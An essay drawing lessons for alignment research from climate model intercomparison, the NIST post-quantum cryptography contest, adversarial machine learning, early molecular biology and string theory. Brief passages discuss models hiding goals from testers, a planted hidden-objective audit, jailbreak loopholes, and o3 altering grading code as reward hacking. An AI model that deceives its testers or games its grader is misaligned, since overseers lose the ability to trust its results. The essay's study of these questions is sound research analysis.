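*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modelling centres bear most of the cost, while much of the credit goes to the people who analyse the results. An alignment version of the arrangement would probably have the same weakness.

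### The seventh phase

Dunne and colleagues set out the design of the seventh phase in October 2025, nine years after the design of the sixth. They added simulations of the climate since 1850 to the compulsory set, along with runs that measure how strongly greenhouse gases and other influences change the planet's energy balance. They also encourage centres to use carbon dioxide emissions as the input and have the model calculate how much stays in the air. Centres had complained that the sixth phase involved too much work at once, so Dunne and colleagues selected a small optional set of urgent experiments for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

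More than 30 centres are likely to contribute, but the results are arriving late. input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026) reports that about 14 centres intended to deliver their first runs by 1 July 2026. The archive was not ready to accept data until early June, after missing two earlier dates. In November EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) announced a seminar on results that centres had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, a climate research programme, plans a workshop in January 2027 on whatever simulations are available by then. The IPCC's deadline is about two months after the workshop.

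Common protocols make models easier to compare by giving them identical inputs, but an error in those inputs then affects every model. One of the delays involved such an error. In February 2026, CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026) warned of a fault in the historical ozone data that the project supplies to centres. The corrected data contained about 10% more ozone, and the project's leaders advised centres that rely on the data to rerun their simulations if they could. A user had noticed the fault and raised it in a public discussion, which is a good argument for publishing the inputs as well as the results.

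### Many models, few families

CMIP's sixth phase included over 60 differently named models, up from about 40 in the fifth, according to *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023). The number of names overstates the models' diversity because CMIP accepts any model that follows its rules, including several versions from one centre and models that a new group has largely copied from an older group.

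*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) reconstructs a family tree of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. The abstract gives 12 main families, while a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium gives 14. On either count, the three largest families supplied about 70% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase, up from 52% in the fifth, which had fewer models.

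Averaging models reduces error less when their errors are positively correlated. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If ρ is 0.2, averaging 60 models is only as good as averaging 4.7 independent ones, and adding more such models can never raise that equivalent number above five. The value of 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for CMIP.

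One remedy is to give each family of related models equal weight. Suppose four models from one family give sensitivities of 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 and 5.1 °C, and two unrelated models give 3.0 and 2.7 °C. The ordinary average of the six is 4.15 °C. If the four related models are replaced by their average of 4.8 °C, and each unrelated model counts as its own family, the overall average falls to 3.5 °C. Kuma also tried dividing each family's weight at every branch of the family tree, so that a model with many close relatives counts for less than a more distantly related one. The two schemes gave very similar results.

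On the real data, weighting lowered average sensitivity in the sixth phase by about 0.25 °C and made almost no difference in the fifth. Merrifield and colleagues identified families by comparing the climates the models produced, and used the models' origins only to check the result. When they counted each family only once, the median sensitivity in the sixth phase fell by 0.43 °C.

Models that share code can still produce different results. The six sixth-phase models descended from one built at Britain's Hadley Centre all behave alike and have above-average climate sensitivity. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, have sensitivities spread widely around the overall average, because each centre adjusts the shared components differently. Alignment agendas with a common ancestor may likewise fail separately, so grouping them by their stated assumptions could be misleading. The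 best evidence of whether they fail together is a record of when each one failed.

Weighting models by their independence may also penalize accurate ones, because good models should resemble each other more as they improve. An earlier method judged accuracy and independence on the same measurements, and critics worried that growing accuracy would be counted as copying. Its developers now use separate measurements for the two.

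Merrifield and colleagues' method helps people who can use only a few models choose which ones. The user decides how much weight to give independence, performance (how well a model reproduces the observed climate) and spread (how wide a range of futures the chosen models cover). A program then searches for the set with the best combined score. Choosing on performance alone can leave the user with several near-copies of one good model. Similarly, a funder who ranks alignment agendas by their test results and backs the top five could end up funding several near-copies of one agenda.

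### How past projections fared

Some climate projections are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compares 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. Some of the others failed because the modellers guessed wrongly about future emissions, which depend on economics and policy. When the paper adjusts for these errors, 14 of the 17 are consistent.

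That is a good record, but it covers only the global average. The models do worse on regional patterns. Dunne and colleagues note that the western Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, the opposite of what the models produce on average. Observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the sixth-phase models' range or outside it.

Newer models were not always better, either. About a fifth of those in the sixth phase had a sensitivity above 5 °C, which other evidence makes very unlikely. Kuma traces the rise in average sensitivity since the fifth phase mainly to the Hadley family and a similar number of models from the largest family. In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped relying on the models' raw average for its main temperature projections and instead combined the models with observations and other evidence.

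Comparing models also did little by itself to settle how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 an American expert panel estimated between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. The IPCC narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 °C in 2021 by drawing on studies of individual processes, temperature records and ancient climates. A comparison project can show researchers where they disagree, but they may need a different kind of evidence to find out who is right.

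### Whether agreement is evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what we can infer when climate models all make the same prediction. If at least one of the models is probably right about the matter, the shared prediction is probably true. Agreement should also raise our confidence if it is much more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Parker concluded that nobody had shown that climate models of the time met either condition for interesting predictions about the future. The models left out some of the same processes, and they were not chosen to represent the full range of ways a model could be wrong.

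To illustrate the second condition, suppose a prediction has a 50% chance of being true, and the models would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true. If they would agree on it only 10% of the time when it was false, their agreement raises the probability that it is true to 90%. If shared errors would make them agree on it 60% of the time when it was false, their agreement raises that probability only to 60%.

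Elisabeth Lloyd, also a philosopher, defended treating agreement between models as evidence in *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015). Climate models represent clouds, oceans and dust in different ways, and scientists have separate evidence for many of these representations. All the models include the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases. Lloyd argues that when such different models all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, their success supports the claim that greenhouse gases caused it.

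Lloyd's argument is convincing for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet. It is much weaker for a claim about rainfall in one region, where the models have no comparable record of success. The Pacific shows that the models can all be wrong at once. Alignment is closer to the rainfall case. If five methods all indicated that an AI model had no hidden goals, Lloyd would want evidence for each method's separate assumptions and a record of correct verdicts on similar AI models. So far, researchers could collect such a record only for today's AI models.

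### What would carry over to alignment

Climate modellers start from settled physics, such as the conservation of energy, and can check their models against about 170 years of observations. Alignment researchers have no equivalent theory, and an AI model, unlike the climate, may behave differently during a test. A climate projection may change the outcome if people read it and cut their emissions, but modellers can allow for that by running several scenarios.

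AIMIP, a newer climate comparison project described in *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), is a closer match for alignment research. It runs common tests on several emulators, which are AI programs that learn to imitate the atmosphere from past data without being given the physics. The emulators do well at the short-term forecasting they were designed for. But when the testers warm all the oceans by the same amount, which is unlike anything in the training data, the emulators give widely differing and mostly unreliable answers. Gavin attributes this to the emulators having learned correlations rather than causes.

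Alignment methods may fail on later AI models in the same way. But climate scientists can compare an emulator's output with a physics-based model's, and alignment researchers have no equivalent for future systems. The most they can do is test a method under conditions that differ sharply from the ones it was built for.

A common protocol for comparing alignment methods could include the kind of test suggested by drug trials, with planted hidden goals and conditions that a method's inventors did not choose. It would also need:

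- fixed copies of the same AI models for every team, with an untreated copy of each as a control
- a short compulsory set of experiments, so that small teams can afford to take part
- a record of the data, tools and assumptions that each method shares with others, so that analysts can weight by family
- publication of every result, including the failures.

The organisers of an alignment version of CMIP would have to keep some experiments secret until the teams run them. Climate centres can read CMIP's protocol years in advance without doing any harm, but published alignment tests may end up in the training data of the next AI model. Someone would also have to pay the teams to run the compulsory experiments, since those would bring them little credit.

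Researchers have already tried parts of this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two of Google's openly released Gemma models. Telling the models what to do in a prompt worked better than every method that altered their internal activity, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Developers who test a new method only against similar ones could easily miss a result like that.

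In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate for any method, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

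## Cryptography and computer security

Unlike climate scientists, cryptographers and computer security researchers face an intelligent opponent who looks for the one case in which a design fails, so average performance is a poor measure of security. A lock that resists 999 keys out of 1,000 is useless against a burglar who can try them all. Some alignment problems are similar, because users try to get around a model's restrictions and a model could hide its aims from the people testing it.

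Cryptographers have run public contests in which rivals found serious flaws in designs before anyone depended on them. By contrast, researchers who tried to protect image-recognition models from small, deliberate changes to an image wrote thousands of papers but made little lasting progress.

### A public contest for new encryption

A large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that most of the internet uses to agree on secret keys and to check who signed a message. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers around the world for replacements. Entrants had to publish their full designs, which anyone could attack.

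| Date | What NIST did | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Accepted entries for the first round, out of 82 submitted | 69 |
| January 2019 | Chose the second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Chose the third round | 7 finalists, 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | Selected designs to standardise, and kept 4 others under study | 4 |
| March 2025 | Selected HQC as a backup | 1 |

Two candidates failed late in NIST's selection process. Rainbow, a signature scheme published in 2005, was one of the seven finalists. In February 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key for its weakest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that grew out of an idea published in 2011, was one of the four designs that NIST kept under study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its weakest version in about an hour on a single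 processor core.

Rainbow went unbroken for about 17 years and SIKE for 11, and each spent more than four of those years in the contest. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using a theorem from 1997, so the mathematics needed to break it existed before SIKE was designed.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of the entries, calculated in 2023 that attackers had broken nearly half of the 69. He counted an entry as broken if its weakest proposed version fell short of the minimum security NIST wanted. Attackers had broken about a quarter of the entries that were still unbroken when the first round ended, and more than a third of those NIST chose for the second round. The higher rate among NIST's choices doesn't necessarily mean it chose badly, since attackers had more reason to study designs that were still in the running, and perhaps nobody has looked hard at some of the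 entries that remain unbroken.

### Different mathematics, shared scrutiny

The entries relied on several kinds of mathematics. Many used lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain nearby points are very hard to find. Rainbow used systems of quadratic equations, and SIKE used maps between elliptic curves. The attacks that broke those two did not affect the lattice designs.

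Three of the four designs that NIST selected in 2022 use lattices, including the two that became the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST later added HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead, in case someone finds a serious weakness in ML-KEM. HQC is slower and sends more data than ML-KEM, so few people would choose it on performance alone.

NIST also concentrated the efforts of cryptanalysts, the people who try to break designs, by cutting the list of candidates at each round. They might have taken longer to find the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE if they had still been studying dozens of other designs. The contest therefore supports both spreading money over designs with different assumptions and concentrating scrutiny on a few designs at a time. An alignment funder could do both by backing many agendas and paying strong independent teams to attack the ones that AI companies are closest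 to relying on.

A result in November 2026 strengthened the case for a backup. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

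The algorithm matters because it shows that enlarging these lattices in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. It doesn't work on lattices without the special structure, but those are less efficient to use. CIRG expects people to improve the attack, and recommends standardising more systems with diverse designs, even with some loss of efficiency. This is an argument for funding work on unfashionable designs even if they aren't better, as long as they are good enough and would fail for different reasons.

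CIRG also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without that record, nobody can tell whether AI models have attacked an unbroken design at length or not at all.

### The failure of a shared assumption

Cryptographers usually cannot prove outright that a design is secure, so they argue that breaking it would require solving a problem everyone believes is hard. Researchers in computational complexity, who study how much computation problems require, also rely on such beliefs. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

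The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three of n true-or-false variables, and must decide whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so checking every one soon becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. If they are right, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

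OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, according to Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. A day later Anthropic published its own refutation, also found by an AI model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

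The improvement is real but appears only for enormous inputs. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the algorithm's actual settings and found that it checks every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for these puzzles.

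The theoretical damage was much wider, because researchers had used ETH, or a stronger version that was refuted along with it, to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but the arguments no longer give any reason to think so. The new algorithm does not help solve some famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

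Experts had been reasonably careful. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The stronger version lasted another ten years. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from about two years earlier on why people believed similar conjectures. One reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none, which the notes describe as worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence".

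A paper that derives results from an assumption doesn't test the assumption. A large literature can therefore grow around a belief that few people are trying to refute, and this could easily happen in alignment. Steering and inoculation prompting both assume that models are poor at deceiving people without practice. Another hundred papers on either method would not make this assumption more likely to be true, and the field would learn more from a few people whose job is to try to disprove it.

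How long an assumption has gone unbroken is also becoming a worse guide to its safety. Twenty-seven years of failed attempts by people to break it is a limited amount of work, and AI companies can now add a great deal more in a few weeks.

### Effects on encryption in use

Nobody has publicly shown that the refutation of ETH weakens any encryption in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, explains that weakening a hardness assumption is different from breaking a standard. To break a standard, an attacker needs an algorithm that is fast on keys of the size people use. The refutation has helped researchers devise attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices, but CIRG describes these attacks as only slightly better than exponential.

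More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or mention ETH. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

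The US National Security Agency had already told operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that one cryptographer inferred from the agency's instructions that a common family of elliptic curves is probably affected. The security firm Bitsight interpreted the same instructions as only a checklist.

Many connections are partly protected against either kind of surprise. When a website supports ML-KEM, current browsers combine it with an elliptic-curve method, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. The two rely on different mathematics, so one discovery is unlikely to break both. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company.

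But replacing encryption is slow. NIST published its first standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after it asked for entries, and many organisations have still not switched. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If Christiano's dates for superintelligence are right, a contest of that length for alignment methods would end too late. AI could greatly shorten the stage in which the entries are attacked, but companies would still have to adopt the winning methods.

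### Nine thousand papers on small changes to images

Research on attacks against machine-learning models went much worse. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented it as a warning to alignment researchers in a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that a tiny change to a picture could make a model misread it. In Carlini's example, a leading model was 88% confident that a picture showed a tabby cat, then 99% confident that it showed guacamole after a change too small for people to notice.

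Researchers then wrote over 9,000 papers on the subject. Carlini measured progress by the best accuracy that any model kept under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. This accuracy rose in roughly a straight line until 2020, then levelled off. Had the trend continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk.

The plateau has several possible explanations. Carlini concedes that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker has full access to the model and controls every pixel. Some researchers also moved on to language models, so less work may have gone into the problem in later years.

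The published defences that failed immediately are stronger evidence that something was wrong with how the field worked. Carlini showed one from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference. The task was easy without a defence, and the model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. The paper's own test suggested that attacks did not reduce this accuracy at all, but after Carlini made a trivial correction to the test, accuracy under attack was 5%.

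*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 defences from top machine-learning conferences that later researchers bypassed, often with methods that already existed when the defences appeared. In those cases, the original teams could have found the flaws themselves.

### Why so many papers gave so little diversity

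These papers were less varied than they might appear. Most researchers used the same definition of the problem, tested on the same few image datasets and made the same mistakes in testing. Many defences worked only by confusing the standard attacks, an approach that Schwinn and colleagues call security through obscurity, so fifty such defences were closer to one attempt than to fifty independent ones.

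NIST's 69 entries were more usefully diverse, because a breakthrough against one kind of mathematics did not break entries based on another. Skilled rivals also attacked them, since a cryptographer who broke a competing entry gained a reputation and improved the chances of their own. In machine-learning security, a team usually tested its own defence and could publish before anyone else had tried to break it.

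Schwinn and colleagues criticize a narrow focus on improving benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation. Funders who count papers or projects can make the same mistake. They need to know each project's assumptions and who outside the team has tried to prove its claims wrong.

Image researchers eventually improved their testing. They wrote guidelines, released a standard set of attacks and set up public rankings that excluded defences too obscure to evaluate. These changes made the lack of progress visible but did not end it. Better evaluation is necessary, but a field also needs an idea that works.

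### Why language models are harder to secure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the situation is now worse and that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper first circulated in 2025. Carlini is one of its four authors, so it does not independently confirm his talk. Schwinn's group separately reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

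Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers could define success exactly. The attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the model's label was either right or wrong. No comparable formula defines a harmful answer or the range of messages a user might send. Attackers who have a copy of a language model can also retrain it. Allowing this in the image problem would make no sense, because attackers could simply train the model to be inaccurate.

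For images, automatic searches found the worst cases better than people did, but for language models, skilled people still did better than the automatic methods that Rando and colleagues reviewed. A language model developer who runs an automatic attack and finds nothing has therefore learned less than an image researcher would have. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone can do this for a language model.

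Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which again raises the problem of correlated errors. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly by blocking everything the judge would notice, even though both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

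Checks by outsiders could also become rarer. Schwinn and colleagues expect that many researchers will lack the computing power or incentive to re-test other people's defences.

They propose simpler targets whose results anyone can check. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden phrase, and challenge others to extract the key. Everyone would know in advance that success is possible, and nobody would need to judge whether an answer was harmful. They also recommend testing openly released models and ask companies to keep unchanged versions of their models available to researchers.

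This advice is awkward because image researchers already had a simple, measurable target and spent ten years on it. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that success on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security, and note that people, not automatic attacks, discovered the past-tense loophole in models' safety training. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve a carefully limited problem are unlikely to solve a vaguer one. Both points are reasonable. A simple target at least lets researchers see that they are failing, but the history of image research is a reason to use several different targets and to replace one when progress on it stops.

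### Whether alignment has to solve the same problem

The most important reply to Carlini is that alignment may not need to withstand every attack. A model without harmful goals could be safe in ordinary use even if a determined expert could trick it. Carlini partly accepts this. He advises alignment researchers to choose problems that do not contain the whole image problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose".

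He still recommends thinking about attackers, since they reveal the worst case. If someone who is trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, the model is very unlikely to misbehave by chance. But a successful attack is weak evidence about accidents, because it may depend on a strange message that no ordinary user would send.

The reply works less well for two alignment problems. A model that hid its aims would be an opponent, and it would look for weaknesses in its tests. Training can also exploit flaws as an attacker would, as reward hacking shows. When o3 altered the grading code, it exploited a flaw that no human attacker had planted. The image record is still a fair warning for these problems.

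Another reply is that text could be easier to defend than pictures, and Carlini agrees that this might help a lot. An attacker can make tiny changes to about a million values in a picture, while a message might have a thousand words or word fragments, each chosen from about 100,000. That still allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages, far too many to check. He worries most that researchers might solve this easier problem and be unable to tell that they had.

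Because language models work in text, defenders can also check what users send and what a model answers. Schwinn and colleagues point to strong results from separate filters that do this, an option that earlier researchers working on images mostly lacked. Companies can add monitoring and further restrictions. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems reduce harm in practice, but warn that they are hard for outsiders to test and that stopping average attacks is different from stopping the worst ones. Control researchers could accept that limit if they only need to make a serious breach unlikely, or to notice one in time.

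Finally, an AI developer controls how its model is trained, and might be able to train one that never becomes an opponent. A cryptographer has no influence over what attackers want. This difference is the strongest reason to expect alignment to go better than defending image models did. But the people defending image models also chose the data and the training method, and could examine every part of the finished model, and that was not enough. An AI developer would still have to find out whether the training had worked, using tests that a deceptive model might recognise.

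## Early molecular biology and theoretical physics

Cryptographers can discard a bad design once somebody breaks it. Most scientists rely on experiments to rule out bad ideas, and when experiments are slow or impossible, a field can follow a few influential people for decades without learning whether they are right. A few leaders and patrons set the direction of both early molecular biology and string theory. Molecular biologists discovered what genes are made of and how cells read them between the 1930s and the 1960s, but string theorists have spent more than forty years on a theory of all matter and forces that nobody has been able to test.

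### Warren Weaver's money

In 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of the natural sciences division at the Rockefeller Foundation, which CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* calls "the Main Event in basic biology" before the Second World War. Weaver thought the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his programme in experimental biology ran from 1933 to 1951, and he is widely credited with coining the term "molecular biology" in 1938.

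The division had mostly looked for leading scientists and institutions, whatever they studied. Weaver chose fields first, then looked for the best people in them, because he feared the money would otherwise "lose significance through scattering". FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* recommends this approach to philanthropists with AI wealth, though not for alignment in particular. It says Weaver spent about 80% of his budget on molecular biology for two decades and did "next to no diversification". The foundation had funded 15 of the 18 people who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965, on average about two decades before the prize.

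Weaver's accounts in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958) suggest that he spread the money more widely than this. Between 1932 and 1959 the foundation committed $88.3 million to the programmes he describes, including $48.9 million for experimental biology. Almost half of this $48.9 million was basic support for biology as a whole, and only $3.3 million went to work combining biology with physics. Weaver also wanted a small reserve for opportunities nobody could predict. He concentrated on a field but backed many laboratories and methods within it. An alignment funder who put everything into one research agenda would be funding a much narrower range of work than Weaver did.

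The Nobel count is also weak evidence of good judgement. A foundation that dominated the funding of basic biology would have supported many future winners even if it had chosen carelessly, and the count leaves out everyone it funded who achieved little. Weaver thought nobody could measure what the money had accomplished, because each grant was "an experiment without a control".

The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that other historians had overstated the Rockefeller Foundation's role. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises the dispute. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest funders and sped up the use of physical techniques in biology. But she argued that this did not make it important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. In her view, the foundation's policy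 helped physicists colonise biology with their instruments.

Four historians published replies. Edward Yoxen saw the foundation's programme as an attempt to select problems, experimental systems and methods and to coordinate the results, which changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied some of the field's questions as well as its techniques. In a later survey, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990), Olby accepted that status and power mattered but rejected the idea that the people with the instruments lacked biological ways of thinking.

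Both sides can agree that the money helped to spread new instruments. Weaver's plan is much harder to credit with the main discoveries, because other funders mattered too. Francis Crick, for example, was working at a laboratory of Britain's Medical Research Council when he and James Watson found the structure of DNA.

### Seven viruses and many methods

One group focused much more narrowly than Weaver did, though on a test organism rather than a theory. The physicist Max Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Luria later recalled that in 1941 they were probably the only two people interested in phages from the point of view of molecular biology. Phages were attractive because they reproduce quickly. About half an hour after one particle infects a bacterium, about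 200 come out.

Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare their results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*.

The treaty left researchers free to choose their own methods and form their own views. Some crossed phages and followed the inherited traits, while others used electron microscopes or radioactive tracers. Sharing an organism made these methods more useful, because results from one could confirm or contradict results from another. If each group had worked on its own organism, researchers might have learned less, even if their work looked more diverse.

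The treaty would have done harm if every biologist had joined it, because some of the best early evidence that genes consist of DNA came from other organisms, including bacteria that cause pneumonia.

From 1945 Delbrück also ran a summer course on phages, with a mathematics test for admission. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947. The National Academy of Sciences reports that of about 130 students in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

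Olby points out that most of the founders of molecular biology had not trained as physicists. Watson had studied biology, Luria medicine and Max Perutz chemistry. The story that physicists modernised a backward science is therefore exaggerated. Delbrück had hoped that living things would reveal new laws of physics, but they did not. The physicists who had a major influence were those who immersed themselves in biology, so funders who are now bringing mathematicians into alignment could pay them to spend a long time with people who experiment on AI models.

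### How biologists corrected a shared mistake

In the 1930s nearly everyone in the field thought genes were made of protein. In the terms of the earlier funding models, their projects were correlated bets on a false assumption. Biologists nevertheless corrected it in about a decade.

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA from dead bacteria could give living ones a new heritable trait. Many colleagues explained the result in other ways, partly because they thought DNA repeated its four chemical units, called bases, in a fixed pattern too monotonous to carry much information. Erwin Chargaff tested this idea with a new technique for separating chemicals, and by 1949 he had shown that the proportions of the bases did not fit such a pattern. By 1952 researchers studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, had found that a phage injects its DNA into the bacterium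 and leaves its protein coat outside.

A year later Watson and Crick proposed the double helix, two strands in which each base pairs with a particular partner. Either strand could therefore serve as a template for a new one. But the old strands might instead stay together during copying, or break into pieces that ended up in both copies. Delbrück, the most influential person in the phage group, favoured the last possibility. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the debate culminated in a 1958 experiment by Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl. They grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of their DNA. After one generation all the DNA was of intermediate density, so the old strands had not stayed together. After two generations half was intermediate and half was light, which ruled out Delbrück's account despite his prestige.

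Researchers solved the genetic code in a similar way. In 1957 Crick proposed that the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. There are 20 amino acids and only 16 possible pairs of bases, so a code word needs at least three bases, which gives 64 combinations. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to a bacterial extract. Their RNA contained only the base uracil, and the extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. Three uracils in a row therefore stood for phenylalanine. Researchers had worked out nearly all the other combinations by about 1966.

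Some research was useful even though the theory behind it was wrong. Many biochemists thought that sets of enzymes, without any template, determined the order of amino acids in proteins. Olby notes that three people closely associated with the modern theory began in that rival programme, and that their former colleagues' work on enzymes helped to explain how cells build proteins. A funder who judged the programme only by whether its theory was right would have undervalued it.

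### How string theory came to dominate

Quantum mechanics describes particles very well, and general relativity does the same for gravity, but physicists have no confirmed theory that combines them. String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations would appear as different particles, including one that carries gravity. The theory requires ten dimensions of space and time, so physicists suppose six are curled up too small to see.

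String theory became popular in 1984, after Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that certain mathematical inconsistencies cancel out. Theorists hoped that only a few ways of curling up the extra dimensions would work and that one would describe our universe. By the early 2000s, they had found at least 10⁵⁰⁰ that worked. Strings would also be far too small to detect, according to Wolchover's *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (2026).

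In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* that his field had reached a premature consensus. By his count, quoted in First Things' *String orthodoxy*, American research universities had in fifteen years appointed only three assistant professors who worked on approaches to quantum gravity other than string theory, all in one research group. Some young string theorists told him they felt obliged to work on the theory whether or not they believed it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit made a similar complaint in *Not Even Wrong*, whose title refers to the theory's lack of testable predictions.

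The best hiring figures come from the *Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill* (2026), a website where physicists post news about jobs. The site warns that its entries are rumours. Erich Poppitz turned them into yearly counts, and *Sociology of Physics*, a Physics Forums discussion, averages his figures for first faculty jobs in the United States and Canada.

| Period | All hires in particle theory per year | String theorists | Share |
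|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15% |

These figures support what Smolin and Woit said about the period around 2000, but string theory's dominance in hiring did not last. 4gravitons' *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024) adds that Poppitz had to judge who counted as a string theorist. Most talks at the field's main annual conference use nothing unique to strings, and many people who made their names in string theory now influence other topics. 4gravitons calls what remains "string friendliness".

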